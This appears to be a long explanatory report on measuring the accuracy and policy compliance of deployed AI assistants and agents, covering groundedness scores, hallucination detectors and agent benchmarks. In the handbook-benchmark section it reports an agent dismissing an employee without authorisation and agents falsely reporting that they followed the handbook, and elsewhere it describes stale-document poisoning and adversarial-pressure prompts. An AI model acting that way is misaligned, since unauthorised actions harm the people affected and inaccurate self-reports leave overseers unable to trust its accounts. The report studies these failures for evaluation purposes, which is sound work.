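Wu's study is much narrower than Bajaj's but more detailed. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, and Wu protected it with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its code and configuration. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it still had 22 incidents during which all the automated indicators stayed green. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of them, often only because a digest seemed shallow. The incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

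Neither of the two extreme cases involved a false answer. In the 13-hour case, the assistant wrote "task complete" in a file whose name activated a special mode. From then on it answered every message with a code word that another component deleted, so the user received nothing. In the other case, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied permission. It also denied permission to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. Wu classifies only four of the 22 incidents as fabrication, and in one of those an ordinary script produced the misleading text.

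Wu included only failures that had stayed silent at first, which excluded any that the tests caught early, so the tests were bound to look almost useless. The study also leaves out failures that were still silent in June. The 70% comes from one system with one attentive owner, who knew what a good digest looked like, whereas a shop's customers usually don't know the returns policy. An AI model also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper.

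One of Wu's findings depends less on the selection. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the configuration checks in place at the time could not have caught 13 of them and could only partly have caught the other two. In 12 cases, the checks missed the problem because it involved something no one had thought to check. For 13 of the 15 incidents, the checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind. The checks therefore mostly protect against kinds of failure that have already happened.

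Bug reports are no better for measuring how often these failures happen. Pandey and Singh argue that loud failures dominate public bug trackers because monitoring draws attention to them. They searched the trackers of three relay programs like LiteLLM and accepted only reports with a specific, traceable cause. Many users complained that a "model got worse", but no report of a change in a model's own behaviour qualified. Such changes may be common, but these complaints rarely contain enough evidence to prove one.

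### What indirect signals can reveal

Operators can use signals other than status codes. People who receive bad answers complain, ask again or phone support, and a broken assistant may start to write longer or shorter replies. Operators can easily measure all of these without judging any answers.

The objection is partly right. Users' reports led Anthropic to its faults in both years. Vinay notes that breakdowns between cooperating models may show up only as repeated attempts or fewer completed tasks. Pandey's operators discovered the fault in the 150-millisecond system by comparing its slow periods with later results, such as how often people overrode its decisions. Even the fault that made Anthropic's assistant forgetful showed up in ordinary operational data. Each deletion stopped the system from reusing stored work, which the company believes is why some users reached their usage limits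 sooner than expected. An engineer could have learned from those data that something was wrong with the sessions, but not that the assistant had forgotten why it was doing things.

Complaint counts work best for detecting large faults. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and the shop normally receives 40 complaints. Chance alone will often move that number by about six in either direction. If the old returns policy makes 50 answers wrong and one in ten of the misled customers complains, the shop gets five extra complaints, too few to distinguish from normal variation. If it makes 1,000 answers wrong, the 100 extra complaints will be obvious. In March 2026, Anthropic could not at first tell reports of a fault from normal variation in feedback. Reading complaints can help even when counting them doesn't, because a single screenshot can prove that an answer was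 wrong.

Complaints also arrive late, perhaps almost three weeks after the false answer in the sofa's case. And some wrong answers please customers. Someone who has just been offered a discount the AI invented will not complain, may give the chat a thumbs-up, and has no need to contact the shop again that day. Repeat contacts can therefore fall because answers have improved or because they have become more agreeable, and OpenAI's experience with ratings suggests that operators should not assume improvement.

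Answer length is similarly ambiguous. Bajaj recommends tracking it, along with how closely new answers resemble older ones. If the shop's assistant stopped adding the compulsory warning about missed payments, each answer about instalments would shorten by about the same amount, and a chart of answer length for that topic would show the drop. But replacing "30 days" with "60 days" would not change the length. Harmless changes can also affect length a great deal. Anthropic found that its model Opus 4.7 was wordier than the one before it, and also better at hard problems.

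All these signals depend on comparison with a normal period. They can prompt an operator to check the answers after an update or a change to the documents. But if a service has given the same wrong answer since launch, as New York's chatbot may have done with its advice on tips, the normal period already contains the error and the signals don't change.

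## How can the accuracy of live answers be measured?

Complaints and answer lengths can suggest that a service's answers have changed, but to find out whether an answer is right, an operator has to compare it with something. People use "accuracy" for at least five such comparisons.

An answer is true if it matches the world or, for a question about an organisation's own rules, the current policy. It is grounded if the documents given to the service support it. Those documents are current if they still apply. An answer is complete if it contains everything the customer needed to know. When the documents don't contain the answer, an accurate service declines to give one.

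| Meaning of "accuracy" | Reference it needs | Does the reference exist when the service answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The facts, or the rule in force today | Sometimes, if the operator keeps an up-to-date record of its rules |
| Groundedness | The documents and tool results in the prompt | Yes |
| Currency | The dates when each document took effect and lapsed | Only if somebody recorded them |
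| Completeness | A list of the points a good answer must contain | Rarely, because someone has to write it for each kind of question |
| Declining when evidence is missing | Knowledge of whether the documents contain the answer | Partly: a checker can read the passages that the search found, but not those it missed |

Groundedness is the only measure whose reference is available on every request, which is probably why monitoring tools offer it. In *Building an LLM evaluation framework*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, Sobolik and Subramanian acknowledge that a stable "ground truth" for customers' questions can be difficult to obtain. Groundedness and accuracy are different measures, though this difficulty makes it tempting to label one as the other. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about Canadian case law, measures them separately by scoring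 the same claims once against a reference answer and once against the documents. This works for prepared questions, but live questions have no reference answer.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

To measure groundedness, a program first splits the answer into claims, each a single factual statement. It then checks whether the documents support each claim. Usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, makes that decision, although some tools use a smaller model trained for the purpose. Finally, the program divides:

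groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

*GSAR* (2026) explains that the open-source toolkit Ragas calls this number faithfulness. The documents have to include whatever the tools returned. Otherwise, a statement drawn from the order record, such as that a sofa arrived 40 days ago, would count as unsupported.

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop how to return an armchair. The search finds the current policy, with its 30-day limit, but the model writes 60 days. Its answer makes ten claims:

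1. The shop accepts returns of armchairs.
2. The armchair must be unused.
3. It must be in its original packaging.
4. The customer has 60 days from delivery to return it.
5. The customer needs the order number.
6. The customer can book a collection on the website.
7. Collection is free.
8. The driver will give the customer a receipt.
9. The refund goes to the card that paid for the order.
10. It arrives within 14 days of collection.

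The policy supports every claim except the fourth, so the answer scores 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Despite this high score, a customer who believes the answer and books a collection on day 45 will get no refund, and the nine true claims will not help them. If the service made this mistake in every answer about returns, the average score would still be 0.9.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such scores can change little when an answer contains an important error. The researchers had GPT-4o answer questions in a paragraph and then falsify the most important fact, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. They scored the answers with FActScore, an established claim-by-claim method that uses the same arithmetic but compares claims with trusted sources instead of the service's own documents. For questions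 with a single correct answer, the average score fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When the researchers counted only the claims that a model had labelled vital, the average fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any claim lacks support. LinkedIn's engineers use this rule for their customer-support assistant (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*). The armchair answer would rightly fail. But a ten-claim answer gives the checker ten chances to raise a false alarm. When Wanner and colleagues failed every answer with a wrong vital claim, they caught 90% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions. They also failed 45% of the untouched ones, though some of those presumably contained errors.

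The formula also treats two kinds of unsupported claim alike. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates claims that the documents refute from ungrounded claims, which the documents don't support but which may still be true. The policy refutes the 60-day deadline. The claim about the driver would be ungrounded if the policy did not mention receipts. An operator might treat refuted claims as more urgent, but it can't ignore ungrounded ones. *CORTEX* (2026) points out that a customer-support service is supposed to answer only from its documents, so unsupported advice can be undesirable even when it is plausible.

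### A perfect score for an outdated answer

Suppose the search instead finds last year's returns policy, which differs from the current one only in its deadline. The model writes the same ten claims. The document now supports all of them, including the 60 days, so the score rises from 0.9 to 1.0, even though the customer is just as misled. If the model had written the correct 30 days, the score would have been 0.9, so the check scores the false answer higher than the true one.

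In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how readily models follow outdated documents. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They found questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, then asked them again with an outdated statement in the prompt. Without an instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their existing knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These percentages come from only about 50 questions per model. But in a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after a single outdated document, so using a more capable model may not give much protection.

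The furniture shop is probably worse off than this, because it tells its assistant to rely only on the shop's documents, which resembles the stronger instruction, and the model has no knowledge of the returns policy that could contradict the page. But the outdated evidence in the experiment was a single sentence with a year attached, and a real page may contain more clues to its age.

Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same guidance with two different current dates, one before the guidance lapsed and one after, and the answers changed only modestly. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The operator therefore needs to record when each rule took effect and when another replaced it, because a "last updated" line on each page is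 not enough.

With those dates, an operator can measure currency without a language model:

currency = answers whose documents were all in force ÷ all answers that used documents

LinkedIn partly solves this by stamping its support articles with a date each time it refreshes the collection and having its assistant search only the latest version. This excludes pages that staff have retired, but not pages they forgot to retire, like the furniture shop's.

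### Missing facts and missing evidence

Groundedness can't reveal an omission, because the formula counts only the claims the answer makes. If the armchair answer left out the deadline, it would score nine out of nine. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact from each answer instead of falsifying it, the average FActScore barely changed, from 82.6% to 82.8%.

To measure completeness, one has to reverse the comparison, starting from a list of necessary facts and counting how many the answer contains:

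completeness = required facts in the answer ÷ all required facts

In the same experiment, the share of vital facts present fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing. The low starting score shows how much the result depends on the list of vital facts. A model had drawn up this list from source documents. A shop could write a much better one for returns, covering the deadline, the condition of the goods, the cost and how to book a collection. A list is harder to write for an open question, such as which sofa would suit a small flat.

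LinkedIn uses its judge, without a list, to check whether the answer addresses every part of the user's question. Wang and colleagues replayed 100 support conversations several times. With a basic assistant that had document search, 5.3% of answers contained unsupported claims and 78.7% were complete. For the full system, the figures were under 0.1% and 87.8%, so about one answer in eight was still incomplete. The figure of under 0.1% is somewhat doubtful because the automatic evaluation agreed with human labels only 87% of the time on a separate sample of chats, which is too low to establish such a small rate.

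Some answers are incomplete in ways only a specialist would notice. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) reports that support answers passed standard metrics even when they misread error codes or didn't follow the prescribed order of troubleshooting steps.

A product that keeps to its documents should decline questions that the documents can't answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. The test used 1,000 factual questions and one web page for each, but 18 of the pages did not contain the answer. When the products answered a question, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time. But on the 18 unanswerable questions, each asked three times, CustomGPT.ai's product gave an answer 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%.

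Many of these answers, including 33 of the 53 from Google's product, were true because the underlying model had learned the facts in training. A shop's returns policy is unlikely to be in the training data, so the same behavior would mostly produce made-up answers about it.

Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. To discourage guessing, Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong one. If a service has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is higher than the 0 for declining only when p is above 0.8. An operator can choose a larger penalty where mistakes are more serious.

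The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to show a difference between its product and OpenAI's. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of all the questions, although only 1.8% were unanswerable. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals even though the search had found the answer.

### How well the detectors work

All these scores depend on a checker that may be wrong. Researchers test checkers on answers that people have labelled. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and recall is the share of answers containing an error that the checker flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

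The results below come from three studies published in 2026: *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues), *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues), and *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat). The studies reused two older datasets, HaluEval and RAGTruth. Injected errors are those that researchers had a model insert on purpose, and natural errors are those that a model made without being told to.

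| Dataset | Errors | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Injected | Mistral 7B, trained on this dataset | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | Mistral 7B, trained on this dataset | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.663 | Chen and colleagues |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.601 | 0.821 | 0.694 | Chen and colleagues |
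| RAGTruth, questions | Natural | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.482 | 0.856 | 0.617 | Chen and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, single claims | Natural | Qwen 2.5 32B as judge | 0.401 | 0.858 | 0.546 | Mulakkayala and colleagues |
| K-FinHallu | Injected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.860 | Cho and colleagues |
| K-FinHallu | Injected | GPT-5 as judge | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.823 | Cho and colleagues |

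In the first two rows, the same small model, trained in the same way, detected injected errors almost perfectly but was mediocre at detecting natural ones, so scores on injected errors can be misleading. The newest models in the table were tested only on injected errors, and their higher scores may partly reflect an easier test. None of these detectors dates from 2026, and the strongest current models may well do better.

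Detectors did worse on longer source texts in TRIVIA+. The Claude judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and every other detector that Chen and colleagues compared this way declined by more. Even after training, individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers took a majority vote of several.

The study by Mulakkayala and colleagues is the closest to the claim-by-claim method. Human annotators found 1,206 unsupported claims among 6,921, which gives a true groundedness of 83%. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, so it would have reported 63%. These cases were difficult because another detector had already picked out the answers as suspicious. Even so, a score that is off by 20 points is a poor measure of absolute quality, though it might still reveal a change.

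Some of the mistakes arise when the program splits the answer into claims. One claim in the study was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the date, so marking the whole claim as either supported or unsupported would not have been quite right.

A detector's precision on a benchmark also doesn't carry over to live traffic, where errors are usually rarer. Half the answers in K-FinHallu were bad, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 11% of the good ones. If 50 of a service's 1,000 answers are bad and the detector's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same, it will catch 42 of the bad answers and raise about 106 false alarms. About seven in ten flags will then be wrong, and a dashboard that counts every flag as an error will show an error rate of about 15% instead of 5%.

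Accuracy scores can also be misleading when the test set is small. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. Two checkers scored 92.7 and 87.8 on a sample from RAGTruth. The sample contained only four unsupported claims and both checkers caught all four, so the gap doesn't show which is better at finding unsupported claims. In an earlier run, one of the checkers missed a single unsupported claim and scored 79.0.

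Cho and colleagues also had the models judge whether refusals were justified, and no off-the-shelf model classified more than 68% of them correctly. The commercial models tended to treat even justified refusals as faults. An operator that relied on such a judge might penalise its assistant for correctly declining to answer.

Some cheaper checkers are nearly as accurate as more expensive models. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that MiniCheck, a small model from 2024, matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents. It also cites a more recent checker that came within about 2.9 points of a frontier model's balanced accuracy at about 1/64 of the price. The evidence on whether examples help a judge is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, reports a substantial improvement from giving a judge a varied set of human-annotated errors,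 but Chen and colleagues found no improvement on TRIVIA+ when they added three examples to their prompt.

### Asking the same question again

Evaluators can also look for errors without any reference by asking the model the same question several times. A model that is making something up may invent a different detail each time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares the answers directly. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how widely they spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if ten answers all give a 30-day deadline, and high if they give five different deadlines.

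When the answers conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, which is useful to know even if nobody can tell which one. Comparing answers could have drawn attention to the New York chatbot's changing advice about withholding rent. But agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because they could all be wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguished errors that a model repeated in all of 15 extra answers from errors that varied. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so semantic entropy may become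 less useful as models improve.

How much this matters depends on the mix of errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on questions about short passages were identical across ten runs. On a different benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reported an overall AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT.

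A second model can help catch errors that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen 2.5 14B made every time. But they tested what models know without documents. If two models both read the shop's old returns policy, both will probably tell the customer they have 60 days to return an item.

### Choosing among the checks

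Before release, operators often test a service on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Sobolik and Subramanian recommend including common, unusual and hostile questions. Running the test is cheap. Do Rosario and colleagues collected about 12,000 answers, most of them graded by three judges, for under $900. Writing the expected answers and keeping them correct is expensive. When the furniture shop shortened its returns period, every expected answer of "60 days" became wrong, and an outdated test would have marked the assistant's correct answers as errors. Wang and colleagues decided that LinkedIn could not rely on fixed sets, because its support material changes constantly and covers more than 36 languages.

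An operator can check answers about an organisation's own rules against a record of those rules. The shop could keep a database that lists the returns period as 30 days, with the date when it took effect. A program would find the deadline in each answer and compare it with the database. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a similar automatic check, which looked for numbers, dates and names that did not appear in the source. But a simple match is not always enough. The sofa answer told the customer that there were 20 days left, a number that appears in no policy. To check it, the program would have to add 30 days to the delivery date, which would show that the deadline had passed.

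Finally, staff can correct answers afterwards. Cho and colleagues describe a field test of a Korean financial service in which people reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as faulty. Experts examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If those 434 were typical of the flagged answers, about 21.9% of all the reviewed answers were hallucinations. In 65 of the 224, the service had answered when the documents contained no answer. The reviewers also flagged answers based on outdated documents, which a groundedness score would have missed. But this kind of review takes many hours of expert time, and the customer may have acted on the answer long before it is corrected.

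| Check | Main cost | Blind spot | Would it catch the sofa answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Writing the answers and keeping them current | Questions that nobody thought to include | Yes, if it covers returns and staff have updated it |
| Live groundedness score | One or more extra model calls per answer | False documents and missing facts | No, it would score 1.0 |
| Lookup in a policy database | Maintaining the records and matching answers to rules | Anything not in the database | Yes, if it can work out the deadline |
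| Agreement across repeated answers | Several extra answers per question | Errors that the model repeats | Probably not |
| Later correction by staff | Staff time | Answers that nobody reviews | Yes, but perhaps too late |

For the furniture shop, the lookup is the obvious place to start. The shop probably has only a few dozen rules about deadlines, prices and fees, and wrong answers about those are the most likely to cost someone money. A groundedness score can then cover the many other questions customers ask, as long as the dashboard doesn't label it "accuracy".

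## How can compliance with an organisation's own policies be measured?

A policy database can be used to confirm that the furniture shop's assistant gave the right returns deadline. It is less useful for checking the rule that every answer about instalments must include a warning about missed payments, because an answer can be true and grounded but still omit the warning.

General safety benchmarks can't detect this either, because they measure the same few things for everyone, such as how often a model makes things up, flatters people or produces toxic text. In an example from finance, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, note that a model could do well on every dimension of TrustLLM, a broad benchmark of trustworthiness, and still break the American brokerage regulator's rules on which investments suit a client, because TrustLLM isn't based on those rules. A larger benchmark would not help,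 since organisations can have opposite rules. One shop may want its assistant to offer a discount to a customer who threatens to leave, while another forbids it. So the operator has to build the test from its own rulebook.

### Turning a rulebook into a test

Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, describe a way to measure compliance with any written policy. They tried it on eleven public documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications for how their models should behave, financial regulations, laws on AI transparency, two reports from the Bank for International Settlements and an acceptable-use policy.

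The method starts by extracting obligations, each with the exact passage it came from. Many don't concern the content of answers. For example, if the furniture shop's rulebook required a manager to review the assistant every quarter, no answer to a customer could break that rule. Rhodes and Singer therefore had three language models from different providers vote on whether an AI assistant could obey or break each obligation in a single response or tool call, and kept those that won a majority. They then removed 88 because testing them would have meant asking for content that model providers prohibit.

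| Stage | Obligations left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the eleven documents | 1,003 |
| Judged testable by most of the panel | 489 |
| Safe to test under the providers' rules | 401 |
| Included in the final test | 397 |

The panel kept 68% of the obligations in the two AI companies' specifications but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulation, which mostly binds firms. Even Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which is about telling people they are dealing with an AI, largely requires companies to design their systems in a certain way. An operator that wants to test its compliance with such a law must first work out what the law requires its assistant to say.

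Next, Rhodes and Singer assign each rule a severity based on its verb. Rules with "must", "shall" or "may not" get a weight of 5, and rules with "should" get 1.5. This works only if someone drafted the policy carefully. If the shop's manager had written "please remember to mention missed payments", the rule would count as minor, whatever consumer credit law requires. With only a few dozen rules, the shop would do better to set the weights by hand.

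A program then writes four test prompts for each rule. For the instalment warning, they might be:

1. A direct request: the customer asks how paying by instalments works.
2. A scenario: the customer describes furnishing a new flat and mentions in passing that they would pay monthly.
3. A boundary case: the customer asks only whether the first payment is due on delivery.
4. Adversarial pressure: the customer says they have read the warning, finds it insulting and wants an answer without it.

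Rhodes and Singer fix the prompts in advance so that every model takes the same test. An LLM judge then reads the rule, the original passage, the prompt and the response. It gives 0 for compliance, 0.5 for a marginal case and 1 for a violation. If the response never engages with the situation, for example because the model declined to discuss it, the judge marks it "not applicable" and it doesn't count towards the score.

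### From grades to a profile

The attainment score combines these grades:

attainment = 1 − (Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the average grade for rule i, and wᵢ is the rule's weight. Suppose the shop tests two rules. The assistant gets 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 on the four prompts about the instalment warning, an average of 0.375. The second, less important rule is that answers about sofas should offer to book a delivery slot. The assistant fails only the boundary case, so its average is 0.25. Its attainment across both rules is 1 − (5 × 0.375 + 1.5 × 0.25) ÷ 6.5, or about 0.65.

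Rhodes and Singer measure the loss under pressure by subtracting attainment on adversarial prompts from attainment on direct ones. The shop's assistant scores 1 on direct requests and 0.23 under pressure, a loss of 0.77, so it mostly follows the rules until a customer objects to them. In the actual test, GPT-4o lost 0.213, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did very slightly better under pressure than on direct requests.

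Rhodes and Singer report these numbers separately, partly because no policy document specifies how to weight attainment against resistance to pressure. An operator can choose its own weights, but a single number would still hide differences such as the one between GPT-4o's attainment of 0.708 on the AI companies' specifications and 0.461 on the transparency laws. An overall average would mostly reflect the specifications, which supplied 295 of the 397 rules. A service can also raise its attainment by declining awkward questions, because those responses are excluded from the score, so needless refusals need to be measured separately. The full design includes a measure of needless refusals and another of whether a model still follows a rule when someone rephrases the question, but Rhodes and Singer have not yet run either at full scale.

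They found that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in OpenAI's own specification, counting a rule as broken if GPT-4o violated it on at least one of four prompts. It broke the rules on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36.2%. The percentage of rules broken at least once tends to rise with the number of prompts per rule, so it can't be interpreted without that number. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because a quarter of the prompts were designed to provoke one.

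By comparison, Haiku broke none of the hard constraints in Anthropic's specification in 88 prompts, and Sonnet broke them in 3 of 87. That comparison favours the Claude models, because every model in the study did better on Anthropic's specification. On OpenAI's specification, both Claude models broke hard constraints on about 19% of prompts.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the panel's selection, a human expert judged 60 obligations without knowing which ones the panel had kept.

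| Type of document | Kept obligations that the expert agreed bind an AI system | Rejected obligations that the expert would have kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 10 of 18 |
| Financial conduct regulation | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 2 of 4 (50.0%) | 0 of 6 |
| Transparency laws and acceptable-use policy | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

The 94.4% is encouraging, but the 50.0% is based on only four obligations, and the study used only one expert. The table is also least informative about the documents most like the furniture shop's rulebook, because the study's only workplace policy is grouped with the laws in the last row. The panel wrongly rejected many passages in the specifications because these often describe how an assistant behaves without phrasing it as a rule. A shop's rulebook might likewise include the statement "our assistant is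 never pushy", which an answer can still violate.

The expert also found that 53 of 56 extracted rules faithfully stated the original obligation, although some had lost a qualification. If "never promise a delivery date unless the warehouse has confirmed it" becomes "never promise a delivery date", the test will penalise correct answers and make the service look less compliant than it is. Someone at the shop could find such errors in an afternoon by comparing each rule with its source.

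The choice of judge matters more. Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade all the responses, then had a Google model and an OpenAI model regrade a sample. The Google judge was more lenient on average and the OpenAI judge stricter. One model's attainment score varied by about 0.22 depending on the judge. But the rankings hardly changed. The Google and OpenAI judges ranked the models identically, and their ranking differed from Claude's only in the order of two models that were 0.02 apart.

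For an operator, this means that a target such as "attainment above 0.85" has little meaning without a named judge. If the judge's provider updates it, the score may move although the service has not changed. Comparing two versions of an assistant with the same judge and the same prompts is much safer. (Whether LLM judges can find violations in real conversations is a further question, which benchmarks such as CompliBench examine.)

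The models in the study are also getting old; its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. In a shortened test, GPT-4o violated OpenAI's hard constraints on 41.5% of prompts, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, violated them on 31.7%. The method will probably remain useful for longer than these figures.

### Rules about what the service does

The rules so far cover what an assistant says. Many assistants can also cancel an order or issue a refund, so a polite, accurate conversation can still end in a forbidden action. An assistant that acts through tools is usually called an agent.

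*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test for such agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal and some personal details. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and can suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The wording of the conversation can vary freely.

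The original version had 115 retail tasks, of which GPT-4o passed about 61%, and 50 airline tasks, of which it passed about 35%. By 2026, leading models were regularly scoring above 80% in these domains, according to *τ-knowledge*, a report from Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind the benchmark. A newer domain, based on a fictional bank, is harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules itself among 698 documents, with an average task drawing on 18.6 of them. Even when Sierra gave the agent the right documents, the best model in March 2026 passed only about 40% of the tasks, so search was only part of the difficulty.

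Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions with noise and interruptions, while text agents that reason before answering completed about 85%. If a voice agent mishears one letter of a name, it can't verify the caller's identity and the rest of the task fails.

Other benchmarks from 2026 extend the idea. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checks 507 business tasks for both the intended changes and unwanted changes to other records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) covers 555 customer management tasks, and an agent passes only if it satisfies every check that the task specifies, which can include the order of its actions. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) places agents in fictional companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. An agent must take every action on a required list and none on a forbidden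 list.

| Benchmark | Highest success rate on a single attempt | Highest success rate on repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with 698 documents (Sierra) | 37.4% (GPT-5.5) | 20.6% for four in a row |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | 66.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.5% for twenty in a row |
| Customer management (Cao) | 83.6% | Not given |
| Company handbooks (Panavas and colleagues) | 36.2% (Claude Fable 5) | Not given |

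These rates are not comparable because the tasks and pass marks differ. In the handbook test, allowing a single failed criterion roughly doubled the leading models' scores. Whether that would be reasonable depends on which criterion failed, since an unauthorised dismissal is far more serious than a badly formatted subject line.

In one of the handbook tasks, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was neither of them emailed the agent, ordering it to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 obeyed the email in every run that the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and dismissed the employee anyway. In nearly all the benchmark's failed runs, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, so an agent's own summary is not reliable evidence of compliance.

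### Succeeding every time

The last column of the table shows pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and they are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits a programmer who can run several solutions and keep one that works, but not a shop issuing refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is made.

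To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if an agent succeeds in three out of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.5.

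The 43% applies only if every task has the same 90% chance of success. At the other extreme, an agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o's 61% success rate on the retail tasks would imply about 2% for eight in a row if all tasks were equally hard, but the measured figure was around 25% because it could handle some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

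If the failures cluster in a few kinds of request, the shop can send those requests to a person, but this doesn't work if the agent fails unpredictably at everything. In tests by Li and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in twenty attempts on 89% of the tasks, but all twenty times on only 11%. Trying each task until it worked would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

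### Following the procedure

A correct final database doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and still pass. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in a later version of τ-bench. In that study, 8% to 17% of the actions that changed the database broke the policy even though the final result was correct.

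*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from the call-centre software company Observe.AI, introduces JourneyBench, which directly scores whether an agent follows a procedure. It represents each procedure as a graph in which the result of each step determines the next. A loan application, for example, goes through an identity check, a credit check and a risk assessment before any decision. If the agent skips a tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order, the conversation scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of details, such as the applicant's number, that the agent entered correctly. The average over all conversations is the User Journey Coverage Score.

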